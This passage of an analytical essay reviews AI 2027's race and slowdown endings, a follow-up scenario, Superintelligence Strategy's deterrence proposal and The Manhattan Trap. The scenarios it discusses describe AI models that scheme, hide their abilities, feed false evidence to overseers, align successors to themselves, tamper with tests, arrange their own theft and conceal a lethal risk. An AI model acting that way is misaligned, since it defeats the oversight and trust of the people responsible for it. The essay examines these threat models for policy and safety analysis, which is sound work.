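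Some evidence of misalignment still emerges because older models read most of Agent-4's research, understand part of it and flag some of its claims as suspicious. The alignment team adds more urgent memos to the many that the company is already ignoring.

In November Agent-4 finishes designing Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to OpenBrain. Agent-5 understands very well what evidence would make the committee stop, and the committee never sees any. Instead it sees reassuring evidence that is polished but false. The committee is easy to persuade because it decided in October that things were probably fine, and nothing bad has happened since.

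China's leader is more worried because Chinese safety researchers have made a frightening case about misalignment. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. Most Americans favour talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why anyone would stop while winning, and the race continues.

*AI 2027* describes December 2027 as probably the last month when people had any plausible chance of keeping control. By 2028 people who had predicted disaster look foolish, because the economy is booming and the AI systems seem helpful and wise. The American and Chinese systems, both misaligned, arrange a peace deal that mainly serves themselves. In 2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

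In this ending, judgement fails before detection does. In October the majority saw genuine evidence and discounted it, so better detectors would have helped only if they had produced evidence that was much harder to dismiss. By December even a very cautious committee would have been judging evidence that Agent-5 had prepared.

### The slowdown ending

The same committee, under heavy public pressure and frightened by the memo, votes the other way. Before shutting Agent-4 down, OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which its copies communicated, so that they have to write to each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, making its alignment team about five times as large.

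The researchers then question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its earlier work, and the copies contradict one another. With the help of a new lie detector, the team works out that Agent-4 had largely learned to read the inner workings of models like itself, and had kept this secret so that it could align its successor to itself. OpenBrain's leaders shut it down on this evidence, though according to a footnote, most people would have needed far less evidence to do so.

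OpenBrain deliberately builds its next model, Safer-1, without the unreadable internal memory it had added to Agent-3 and Agent-4, so the model has to reason in English. The company also avoids training the written reasoning to look good, since that could teach the model to hide things. Safer-1 speeds up AI research by a factor of about 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, because OpenBrain trained it in much the same way, but people can follow its thinking and would quickly spot any serious plotting.

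Readable reasoning also makes the underlying misalignment much easier to work on. The team changes the training, reads the new model's reasoning, compares it with the written rules and tries again. In January 2028, after many misaligned models, the team produces Safer-2, which is aligned and has readable reasoning.

In an appendix on this strategy, AI 2027 suggests that OpenBrain might devote 40 percent of its computing budget to alignment training instead of 1 percent. It also says that AI systems do most of the thinking and all of the coding, work that would take hundreds of top human researchers many years to do alone. The ending therefore depends on automated alignment research as heavily as Aschenbrenner's plan does.

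| Model | Date in the story | Alignment | What people can tell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Mostly aligned, with some flattery | Most of its faults |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Misaligned but not plotting | Its honesty on checkable questions only |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Adversarially misaligned | Suspicious signs, and later proof if they investigate |
| Agent-5 (race) | November 2027 | Loyal to Agent-4 | Almost nothing reliable |
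| Safer-1 (slowdown) | October 2027 | Misaligned | Its reasoning, in English |
| Safer-2 (slowdown) | January 2028 | Aligned | Its reasoning, in English |
| Safer-3 (slowdown) | February 2028 | Apparently aligned | Little directly, but Safer-2 can check it |
| Safer-4 (slowdown) | April 2028 | Aligned, as the story turns out | A safety case written mostly by AI systems |

OpenBrain loses its lead because of the rebuilding, then slowly regains it after the government gives the company its American rivals' computing power. By then OpenBrain is in a hurry again. When Safer-4 becomes superintelligent, the human researchers can't keep up with it and disagree about whether it is really aligned. Some beg for more time but don't get it.

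Both endings therefore leave people relying on arguments that AI systems have written. In the slowdown ending, those arguments come from a chain of models that began with Safer-2, whose reasoning people read themselves. If they had misjudged Safer-2, or if a later step in the chain had failed, they would probably have found out too late.

On China's side of this ending, suspecting misalignment does little to help a developer that can't slow down. DeepCent suspects that its model has the same fault as Agent-4. Hundreds of experts claim to have fixes that barely reduce performance, and the company picks one that sounds convincing to everyone in the room, but it doesn't work. American diplomats later warn that DeepCent's model is probably misaligned and offer a set of tests. China has older models run the tests, and DeepCent's model passes. The Americans suspect that the model has tampered with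 the tests, but the Chinese leadership doesn't act on the warning.

### What has to go right

The slowdown ending depends on at least four pieces of good luck. Evidence against Agent-4 has to appear while people can still act on it. They have to be able to investigate Agent-4 and switch it off without Agent-4 preventing it. A model that reasons in readable English has to be both honest enough to learn from and capable enough to be useful. The fix has to take about three months. If these were independent and each had a 70 percent chance, all four would happen about a quarter of the time.

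*AI 2027* says in a footnote that it is "very plausible" that scheming like Agent-4's would go uncaught, since the model is already somewhat better than people at the relevant research. It also says that OpenBrain's effort to look for scheming is only a best guess, and that how hard a real company would look is unknown. The memo and the vote in the scenario both depend on the evidence this effort finds.

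Since the scenario came out, it has become harder to assume that a model's reasoning will be readable. OpenBrain can return to a model that reasons in English because it still has an older model to build on and knows how to train one that thinks in words. Real developers could do something similar, but OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute both found in 2026 that recent models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

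The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what seemed most plausible. It then wrote the slowdown ending to show the most likely way people might stay in control from the same starting point. The team prefers slowing down to racing but doesn't recommend this ending as a plan. An appendix says the ending makes "optimistic technical alignment assumptions" and describes it as muddling through on luck, rude awakenings and hard work.

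Lifland told AXRP that the team spent some time trying to write a good ending that would still work if a pause of two or three months weren't enough to solve alignment. They couldn't come up with one that seemed realistic, because it required governments to cooperate in ways they found hard to believe. This is a revealing failure. The slowdown ending assumes a quick fix partly because the writers couldn't find a believable way for anyone to get more time. (The group has since proposed a way, and now wants the world to delay superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.)

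The preference for slowing down also depends on the forecast of misalignment. According to the same appendix, most leading AI companies seem to be aiming for something like the race ending, but they expect their models to be aligned from the start. The October vote to continue would have killed no one if the companies were right, though a handful of people would still control an extraordinarily powerful system. If they were wrong, it would have been the last good opportunity to stop.

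### When Agent-4 does not accept shutdown

Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind AI 2027, published another scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, written mostly by Steven Veld. It makes two main changes to the original. OpenBrain now has two American rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4 plans for the possibility that people will try to shut it down. Kokotajlo admits in a comment on the scenario that the original slowdown ending was flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies".

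This version has a much clearer early warning. A hospital network asks Neuro-2, a model from one of the rivals, to update its automatic medication software. The model removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four intensive-care patients die. Its logs show that it had identified the risk and didn't tell the engineers. The company withdraws the model and raises safety's share of its computing power from 4 to 9 percent, and Congress funds more research. As a result, the public and the government are more ready to act when the memo about Agent-4 leaks.

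The President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, a competitor's model, to test each other. Elara-3 is aligned and becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is not. But Agent-4 is more capable and casts doubt on Elara-3's findings, so the results look ambiguous to the human scientists interpreting them. The White House still decides that it can't keep running a model that is more likely than not misaligned, and orders OpenBrain to terminate every copy.

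The government makes a good decision on the evidence it has, but too late, because Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. Agent-4 later spreads much further, and more than a dozen governments start using it, some because they don't trust the American account of why it was shut down. After a military crisis, Elara-3 negotiates a settlement. Humanity survives but gives up three quarters of the resources of space.

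The AI Futures Project scenario weakens one of the most attractive features of the original ending, which is that OpenBrain does no harm by keeping Agent-4 running while it gathers proof. If a model uses that time to prepare, waiting for proof is dangerous, and officials would have to act on weaker evidence than most governments would like. They would sometimes shut down a harmless model, at a considerable loss, and might never learn that it was harmless.

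In Veld's outcome, people keep the Earth and a share of everything else, so it isn't wholly pessimistic. But he assumed that alignment was slightly easier than in the original, and he says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. Kokotajlo found the sudden treaty a little too hopeful, though he said such things happen quite often in the team's tabletop exercises.

### Objections to the misalignment forecast

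One argument Kokotajlo lists against his own view is that a model that really followed its rules would also do well in training, so there is no obvious reason for it to acquire some other goal. He answers that wherever graders mistake the appearance of honesty for honesty, the rewards conflict with the rules, and training pushes a rule-following model towards whatever the graders like.

But he accepts that such cases might be rare. Training has a limited number of steps, and a conflict that almost never comes up may have little effect on what the model learns. He adds that if a model were simply pursuing reward, a competent safety team could probably catch it by setting up a situation where breaking the rules would obviously increase its reward. Much of the disagreement is about how often graders reward the wrong thing, which could be quite different at a company more careful than OpenBrain.

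Agent-4's complete indifference to people is easier to question. A footnote in *AI 2027* says it is quite plausible that such a model would care about humans to some extent. Lifland recalled giving the goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent, and pointed out that any specific guess about an AI's goals is unlikely to be right. This is a reasonable defence of the general forecast, but it also means that the deaths in 2030 don't follow automatically from misalignment, since a model that cared about people a little might take over and leave them alive.

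Another criticism, from *AI 2027 Response*, is that Agent-4 would have reason to distrust its successor, Agent-5, because making a smarter system share its goals is the same problem that OpenBrain failed to solve. *AI 2027* answers that Agent-4 is far better equipped to solve it, with 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed, compared with about ten human specialists. Agent-4 could also build copies of itself into the new design.

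That may be enough, though AI 2027 acknowledges in a footnote that aligning a successor might be hard, and gives this as one reason a misaligned model might try to escape instead. A model that expects to align its successor can stay useful and wait, while one that doesn't might stall or try to break out, either of which people would be more likely to notice.

*AI 2027 Response* also criticizes the scenario for neglecting OpenBrain's American rivals. Lifland largely agrees. He told AXRP that OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the team began writing in early 2024, and that by publication the race looked closer but the story was hard to change. He thinks a close race could make companies less willing to slow down. It would probably also shrink the gap between companies' internal and released models, so outsiders would know more about what the newest models can do. Veld adds that with more companies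 at the frontier, at least one is more likely to get alignment right.

Nobody has yet turned these arguments into a proper forecast. Lifland has tried a very simple model in which the chance of alignment depends on how much computing power a company devotes to it and how well the company's leaders make decisions. He thinks such a model is of little use unless it can also estimate which goals a given kind of training would produce, and he doesn't know how to build that part.

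## Superintelligence Strategy: loss of control as one risk among several

In *AI 2027*, the decision to slow down depends on whether ten officials and executives believe that a particular model is misaligned. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes a case for restraint that doesn't depend on that belief. It argues that every state has good reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence alone, whether or not the rival can control it.

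### Three dangers and three responses

The expert version of the paper groups the dangers of advanced AI under competition between states, terrorism and loss of control. If only one state had superintelligence, it might develop "superweapons" that defeat nuclear deterrence, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare its advantage to the conquistadors' over the Aztecs. Terrorists could use far less capable AI to make a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure. People could also lose control of the AI.

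Superintelligence Strategy proposes deterrence against rival states, nonproliferation against terrorists, and competitiveness to keep a country strong as AI spreads. Deterrence means MAIM, the threat of sabotage. Nonproliferation means tracking advanced chips, guarding the files that contain trained models, and building safeguards into the models. Competitiveness includes making AI chips at home and letting more AI scientists immigrate. Superintelligence Strategy also discusses a moratorium past some dangerous level of capability, but argues that one would be unlikely to last while states cannot reliably verify that others are complying.

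*Superintelligence Strategy* has a chapter each on deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness, but covers loss of control mainly in one section of its chapter on threats. The topic also comes up in part of the section on AI security and in an answer to a frequently asked question about "solving the alignment problem". In his review, *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the section on loss of control excellent given its brevity.

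"Superintelligence Strategy" says little about alignment, partly because it presents alignment as a problem that a technical fix is unlikely to settle. It separates "tame" problems, which engineers can define and solve, from "wicked" ones, which keep changing as people work on them. It classes getting current AI systems to follow instructions as tame and keeping control of automated AI research as wicked.

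### How people might lose control

Hendrycks and colleagues describe three routes to loss of control. In one, control erodes slowly as companies and armies come to depend on automation. In another, someone deliberately releases a dangerous system, which could copy itself and gather resources until stopping it required greater sacrifices than anyone would accept.

The third is what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research and development. In today's AI-assisted research, people still decide what to build. A recursion may or may not speed up into an intelligence explosion. The paper calls loss of control "highly likely and the default" if a state runs a recursion at full speed.

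This view is more pessimistic than Aschenbrenner's, although he gives alignment much more space. But the claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* applies only to a fast recursion with little human oversight. It leaves open whether people could control a slow recursion, and the paper's long-term plan depends on their being able to.

The three responses don't cover these routes equally well. Nonproliferation makes deliberate release harder, since fewer people would have the chips and the models. Deterrence is aimed at the recursion. Erosion is the hardest to address, because a country that slowly becomes dependent on its own AI isn't threatening anyone, and its rivals have nothing to sabotage. Competitiveness could even make erosion worse, since it encourages states to strengthen their economies and armed forces with AI.

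Hendrycks has since warned, in *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026), that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs, because they want as much well-being in it as possible. Better alignment methods would not prevent this, because the AI would be doing what its makers wanted. They also would not stop terrorists from deliberately releasing an AI, so part of the loss-of-control problem would remain even if alignment turned out to be easy.

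### Either way, a rival is threatened

*Superintelligence Strategy* bases its case for deterrence on the premise that a state with superintelligence would endanger everyone if it lost control of it, and would endanger its rivals if it kept control. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no great power would wait to find out which happens.

This seems to remove the need to agree about alignment. An American official who is sure that engineers will control superintelligence and a Chinese official who is sure they won't can both see why China would want to stop an American project. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that a state can't rely on a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully. They say American assurances would not reassure Russia.

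The dilemma does depend on another assumption, which is that a state in control of superintelligence could really dominate the others. A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. From the rival's point of view:

chance of a threat = chance that the builder loses control + (chance that it keeps control × chance that it could then dominate)

Suppose a strategist in Beijing thinks that an American superintelligence that stayed under American control would have an 80 percent chance of dominating China. The total threat to China is then 82 percent if the chance of losing control is 10 percent, and 98 percent if that chance is 90 percent. Either figure is reason enough to act, so the difficulty of alignment hardly matters to the decision.

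But a strategist who puts the chance of domination at only 20 percent faces a total threat of 28 percent if alignment is easy and 92 percent if it is hard. That strategist would need to know a lot about alignment before risking a war.

This view is reasonable. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, works through the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He points out that even an early superintelligence might fail to disable every nuclear weapon at once. A country can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and a few dozen surviving warheads would still be a terrible threat. Even so, he thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence.

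### The argument with alignment easy, then hard

Even if everyone knew that alignment was easy, China would have a motive for sabotage as long as it expected American domination. But the United States would then have far more to gain from a secret project, because success would give it a superintelligence that obeys, and only the fear of attack would hold it back.

America's allies would also have less reason to object if control were easy. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a recursion in any state would justifiably alarm even that state's allies, since a loss of control would threaten them too. Without that threat, many allies might be quite happy for their protector to win.

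If everyone knew that alignment was very hard, a secret project would not benefit its owner, who would lose control along with everyone else. China's demand that the United States stop would match what the United States already wanted. Delaney notes that an American government could save face by saying that it was holding back over its own safety worries. Deterrence would work well, but it would mainly be needed against a leader who gambled or misjudged the odds.

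Deterrence is most needed when the two sides disagree about whether superintelligence can be controlled. If American leaders are confident they can control it and Chinese leaders expect it to cause human extinction, China may be willing to go as far as missile strikes. The Americans may see the talk of extinction as an excuse to deny them a victory. Both sides would be acting sensibly given their beliefs, and a shared view of alignment would make war much less likely.

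If superintelligence is as powerful as "Superintelligence Strategy" predicts, a rival has a motive to interfere whatever anyone believes about alignment. But how hard the leader will resist, and whether its allies will back it, still depend heavily on how difficult they all think superintelligence would be to control.

### What the extra time is for

Hendrycks and colleagues accept, in their answer about "solving the alignment problem", that sabotage can delay a dangerous project without making the next one safe. They think it unwise to rely on technical solutions prepared in advance, because a fast recursion would create unforeseen problems. They would rather use deterrence to postpone a recursion until its benefits more clearly justify the risk, and to push states towards slower versions that people can control.

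*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests in its conclusion that, after a period of economic growth and better relations, states could together carry out a "slow, multilaterally supervised intelligence recursion", with a low tolerance for risk and an agreement to share the benefits. This approach would delay superintelligence without preventing it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also considers a state that makes a desperate attempt to build superintelligence despite the threats. That state could use its advanced AI systems to develop new safeguards quickly, but the paper says nobody should plan on this. Aschenbrenner does plan on it, since automated alignment research is the second stage of his approach.

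Deterrence can give a front-runner more time than Aschenbrenner's lead, because both sides have to hold back. A front-runner with a two-month lead could in principle wait for years and still have it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on cooperation and deterrence, also describes the slowdown as reciprocal. It considers a permanent halt to AI progress through deterrence implausible, although deterrence could hold back the most advanced systems for a while.

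Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM would hold "for some years", until states can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement. Nobody knows whether that would be long enough to solve alignment. It might be if alignment takes five more years of research, but if it takes thirty, states would have to maintain the standoff while chips and algorithms improved and a secret project became easier to hide.

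"Superintelligence Strategy" also does not specify who would judge that a recursion had become safe enough to begin, or on what evidence. A few years of delay would not answer these questions without alignment research, and a strategy built around threats gives governments little reason to fund that research.

Mowshowitz finds the paper's measures for controlling a recursion insufficient, but argues that good measures would be a reason to go ahead with superintelligence rather than pursue MAIM. He is right about a builder that fears only loss of control. But a rival would still have to worry about a superintelligence that its owner controls perfectly, so good control methods would weaken the case for deterrence without removing it.

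The practical result looks a lot like what some of the people most pessimistic about alignment want. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for an international moratorium on frontier AI and said its members should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. *Refining MAIM* (2025), the institute's analysis of the deterrence proposal, notes that an enforced limit depends on there being some level of progress that outsiders can detect and stop before anyone reaches smarter-than-human AI. It also treats limits at home as necessary for deterrence, since a state can hardly threaten others for doing what its own companies do.

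### Whether deterrence would work, and whether to want it

Delaney distinguishes the prediction that threats and sabotage will slow AI development from the recommendation that people should try to make this happen. People in the debate often conflate the two.

For the prediction to come true, China has to expect to be nearly powerless if the United States gets superintelligence alone. It then has to delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, which might begin with cyberattacks and could in theory extend to nuclear strikes. Finally, the United States has to back down instead of risking a world war. Delaney gives these steps probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming the earlier ones have happened, so the probability of all three is about 25 percent.

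That is much lower than the paper suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the situation of the AI superpowers, but Mowshowitz finds it strange to treat MAIM as the default. For it to hold, everyone would have to believe that superintelligence is near, that a rival will attack to prevent it, and that the attack will either succeed or lead to total war. He mentions North Korea, which built nuclear weapons after correctly betting that nobody would escalate far enough to stop it.

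The recommendation depends directly on alignment. Delaney compares a future in which the United States races ahead with one in which the two countries agree to a long joint slowdown. He values each by multiplying the chance of solving alignment by how good the resulting world would be. He also considers a third outcome, in which deterrence fails and leads to nuclear war.

In an example with invented numbers, an American official assigns a value of 1 to an American-dominated future with aligned AI, 0.8 to a future shared with China, and 0 to both nuclear war and misaligned superintelligence. An attempt at deterrence has a 10 percent chance of ending in war. If the chance of alignment with extra time is 70 percent, deterrence is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.50.

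| If alignment is... | Chance of success in a race | Chance with extra time | Value of racing | Value of deterrence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 95% | 99% | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Hard, but time helps | 20% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Nearly impossible | 2% | 3% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With these values, the official should prefer racing if alignment is easy. Deterrence is clearly better if alignment is hard and a few extra years would help a lot. If alignment is nearly impossible, neither option is much good, and the official should look for a way to get far more time. The choice depends more on how much the extra years would improve the odds than on how hard alignment is.

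A Chinese official might value an American-dominated future at only 0.1, and would then prefer deterrence in every row. So the dilemma is convincing as an account of what rivals want, but much less convincing as advice to the leading country.

Delaney suggests that people who prefer deterrence might put data centers in remote places, so that sabotage kills fewer people, and stop short of the strongest cybersecurity. People who prefer racing might instead harden their facilities. He recommends technical alignment research to both groups because it would shorten any pause the world might need.

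### RAND's critics and the question of speed

The sharpest criticism has come from researchers at RAND, a think tank that did much of the early American work on nuclear strategy. Michael Mazarr repeats and extends it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He thinks the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Because there would be no obvious moment to strike, each side would watch the other with near paranoia, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

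In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Delaney had made the related objection that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack, while AI development has no obvious equivalent. A commentary in AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that states could observe a rival's progress reliably enough to act in time.

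Hendrycks and Khoja answered these critics in September 2025 in an essay that Khoja thinks may make the case for deterrence better than the original paper. They argue that many of the complaints apply to any race to superintelligence, because states would spy on one another and consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They therefore think it is better to agree on rules and build up pressure in steps.

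Superintelligence Strategy also proposes a red line, saying that sabotage would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs were designing the next generation of AI with full autonomy. It adds that a vague line can still deter, since nobody has tested exactly how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

Drawing the line at a recursion makes good sense if control is the worry, because "Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that people would lose control at that point. But AI already does a growing share of AI research, and companies are approaching full autonomy gradually. Delaney warns that a state could keep taking small steps, each too small to provoke an attack. A rival that thinks alignment is hard would want to draw the line early, while one that fears only military defeat could wait longer.

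David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that it would take months to years by most projections, and that inspections could support earlier limits with a wider safety margin. If Abecassis is right, though, deterrence fails just when control is hardest, because developers would have no time to notice misalignment and rivals would have no time to stop them.

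Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND asked why a threat of sabotage would deter anyone, since a state that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed. The reply is that threats can change how a state builds AI even if it refuses to stop. If rivals threaten to sabotage only autonomous research and leave supervised research alone, a determined state has a reason to keep people involved. Encouraging this may be the most useful thing deterrence could do for alignment. It doesn't require a permanent halt, but outsiders must be able to tell supervised from autonomous research inside another state's data center.

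Mazarr instead expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, with no single moment that gives one country total dominance. Loss of control would appear as a series of separate and sometimes serious incidents. He therefore proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each improves its intelligence gathering and keeps up in AI. Each would also make its society more resilient, partly through work on alignment and control.

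RAND's Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also put resilience first in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, by making the country's AI industry hard to knock out and preparing to counter new weapons. They say it is not meant to win the race or restrict its pace.

Both proposals make more sense if alignment failures come early and stay small enough to survive. If a rogue agent damages a power grid, a country can recover and learn from it. Resilience offers much less against a superintelligence that hides its aims until it can win. Hidden, dispersed and heavily defended data centers could then be a liability, since they would also be harder to shut down from outside. Mazarr is probably right that gradual progress would make preventive war less tempting, but misalignment could still appear suddenly.

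A newer RAND paper is more openly agnostic. According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 473*, it argues that the United States should keep its options open because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown. It recommends investing in AI safety, ways to see what the most advanced systems can do, and technology to verify possible agreements. These tools would help with either deterrence or a treaty, though a government would still have to decide when to use them.

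### Open to sabotage, open to theft

Deterrence by sabotage requires AI projects to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects so much that rivals see the hardening as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if projects became immune to hacking and covert sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack, a dangerously unstable situation.

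Someone who worries mainly about alignment may want much tighter security. In a November interview, Paul Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, said that AI companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets (Patel, 2026). Otherwise, he said, China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. He thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence.

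A country could in principle protect its models from theft while leaving its power lines and cooling systems exposed to attack. But hackers who can get into a data center to ruin a training run may also be able to copy the model. A government that adopts MAIM would have to leave its project open to sabotage while preventing rivals from copying the model, which they might run with less care.

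## The Manhattan Trap: do the reasons to race also make control harder?

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to let its owner dominate every other country, and concludes that the United States should build it first. *The Manhattan Trap* starts from the same expectation but concludes that nobody should race. Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, and Gideon Futerman, of the University of Oxford, published the paper in December 2024, a month after a congressional commission called for an AI "Manhattan Project".

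*The Manhattan Trap* criticizes the case for racing while granting, for the sake of argument, two assumptions that case needs: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. The paper takes no position on how likely loss of control is. That makes its argument attractive, because people who disagree about alignment could all accept it. But a government deciding whether to build would still need some estimate of the risk.

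### What a decisive advantage implies

To give its owner a decisive advantage, a system would have to stop a nuclear power from retaliating and beat every other advanced AI system of its time, as well as any alliance of armies and AI systems that might form against it. Losing control of something that powerful would threaten the country that built it as much as it would threaten that country's enemies. The assumption that makes superintelligence worth racing for therefore also implies that failure would be more dangerous.

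Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI could give one country a decisive advantage, countries would have a reason to race but also a higher chance of failing to control it. If AI improved gradually, other countries could keep up and nobody would get far enough ahead to dominate. A decisive advantage therefore suggests very fast progress, perhaps an intelligence explosion, which would leave too little time for alignment, as Aschenbrenner fears. A race would also push developers to move people and computing power from control to capabilities.

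This shows that the risk is higher than it would be with slow progress, but not that it is high. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 1 percent with slow progress might put it at 3 percent with fast progress and still want to race. Katzke and Futerman's summary blurs this difference by calling the probability high. Their point about how much harm losing control would do is better supported.

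"The Manhattan Trap" also raises a problem for anyone who wants to use a lead to work on safety. It lists three ways the United States could build superintelligence without a serious risk of war: its rivals don't understand what is at stake, the project stays secret, or the rivals think they can still win. The first would remove the reason to race, and the second is unlikely for such a large project. The third requires a close race, in which nobody has months to spare for alignment. The comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wants would therefore also give China the most reason to attack.

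### A trust dilemma

People who call the race inevitable usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had raced. Aschenbrenner's worry that either side could break out of a treaty fits this model.

Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Each side would rather hold back if the other does, and would rather race if the other races. The table compares the payoffs in a trust dilemma with those in the prisoner's dilemma, which *Against racing to AGI* uses to describe the usual view of the race.

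| What happens | One side's payoff in the trust dilemma | Its payoff in the prisoner's dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 10 | 3 |
| It races alone | 2 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

(The trust dilemma as printed in *The Manhattan Trap* makes sense only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell. Read the usual way, it would make restraint the best choice whatever the other side did.)

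The two games differ in whether a side does better by racing alone than by both sides holding back. Katzke and Futerman give racing alone a low value because it could provoke a war, end in loss of control, or give the few people who run the system enough power to overthrow their own government. Making mutual racing worse would not be enough to change the game. If each side in the prisoner's dilemma got 1 instead of 2 when both raced, a lone racer would still get 4, and each side would still be tempted to cheat.

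A trust dilemma has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and the result depends on how confident each side is that the other will hold back. Suppose one side thinks there is a chance c that its rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10c, and racing is worth 2c + (1 − c). Holding back is the better choice when c is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification could be far from perfect and still work.

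But the payoff of 10 for mutual restraint in "The Manhattan Trap" is only illustrative. The paper says its analysis would hold even if states only mildly preferred mutual restraint. The game would still be a trust dilemma, but states would need much better inspectors. If the payoff were 2.5 instead of 10, each side would have to be 67 percent confident that the other would hold back.

### A 10 percent risk against a 20 percent risk

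Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which building superintelligence makes sense for a government that cares only about survival. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. If it holds back, it estimates a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. The American government considers all these outcomes equally bad, so it builds because that carries the lower risk.

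In this example the United States is 80 percent confident that China will hold back, but it would need to be more than 90 percent confident to hold back itself. The threshold in the table is only 11 percent, even though both cases are trust dilemmas.

The example depends heavily on treating domination as equal to extinction. A more general rule, which is an illustration and doesn't come from the paper, is to build if

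p < r × [q + (1 − q) × d]

Here p is the chance of losing control of one's own system, r is the chance that the rival builds if one holds back, and q is the chance that the rival loses control. The last term, d, is how bad domination would be compared with extinction, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (just as bad). The left side is the risk from building and the right side is the risk from holding back.

If p and q are both 10 percent, r is 20 percent and d is 0.25, the right side is 0.20 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.25) = 0.065. That is less than 0.10, so the government should hold back. If the rival is certain to build, the right side rises to 0.325 and building is better. The next table shows how likely the rival must be to build before the rule favours building.

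| Chance that either builder loses control | If domination is as bad as extinction | If domination is a quarter as bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |

The harder alignment is, the more certain a government has to be that its rival will build before it builds too. But if the rival will definitely build, building is the better choice however hard alignment is. The country faces the same risk of losing control either way, and by building first it at least avoids domination by its rival. So someone very pessimistic about alignment can still favour racing if they are sure that China won't stop.

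This rule treats p and r as fixed, although a government's own choices affect both. Suppose the rival has a 50 percent chance of building, with the other numbers as before. Holding back then carries a risk of about 16 percent, so a government with a 10 percent chance of losing control should build. If rushing doubles that chance to 20 percent, the government should hold back. A deal could also change the answer by making the rival less likely to build.

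Some experimental evidence suggests that competition makes people less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the unsafe choice always earns more points in the current round but adds to a risk of disaster. Two players who always choose safety can expect 59 points each. Two who never do get 68 each if they avoid disaster and none if they don't, so they do worse on average once the risk is above about 13 percent. As the title says, falling behind drove players towards unsafe development. Governments might behave differently because they have more at stake.

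### When a trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma

RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) is the closest published test of the trust dilemma. It models two countries that each choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects risk. A country that speeds up alone is more likely to finish first, but if either speeds up, both suffer a shared loss that represents risks such as war and uncontrolled AI.

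Suppose that finishing first is worth 100 and finishing second is worth 20, and that speeding up alone raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50 to 75 percent. The country then gains 20, a quarter of the difference between the prizes. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared harm is less than 20, and in a coordination game with the same two stable outcomes as the trust dilemma if it is more than 20. So by this account, Katzke and Futerman are right only for some values of the risk.

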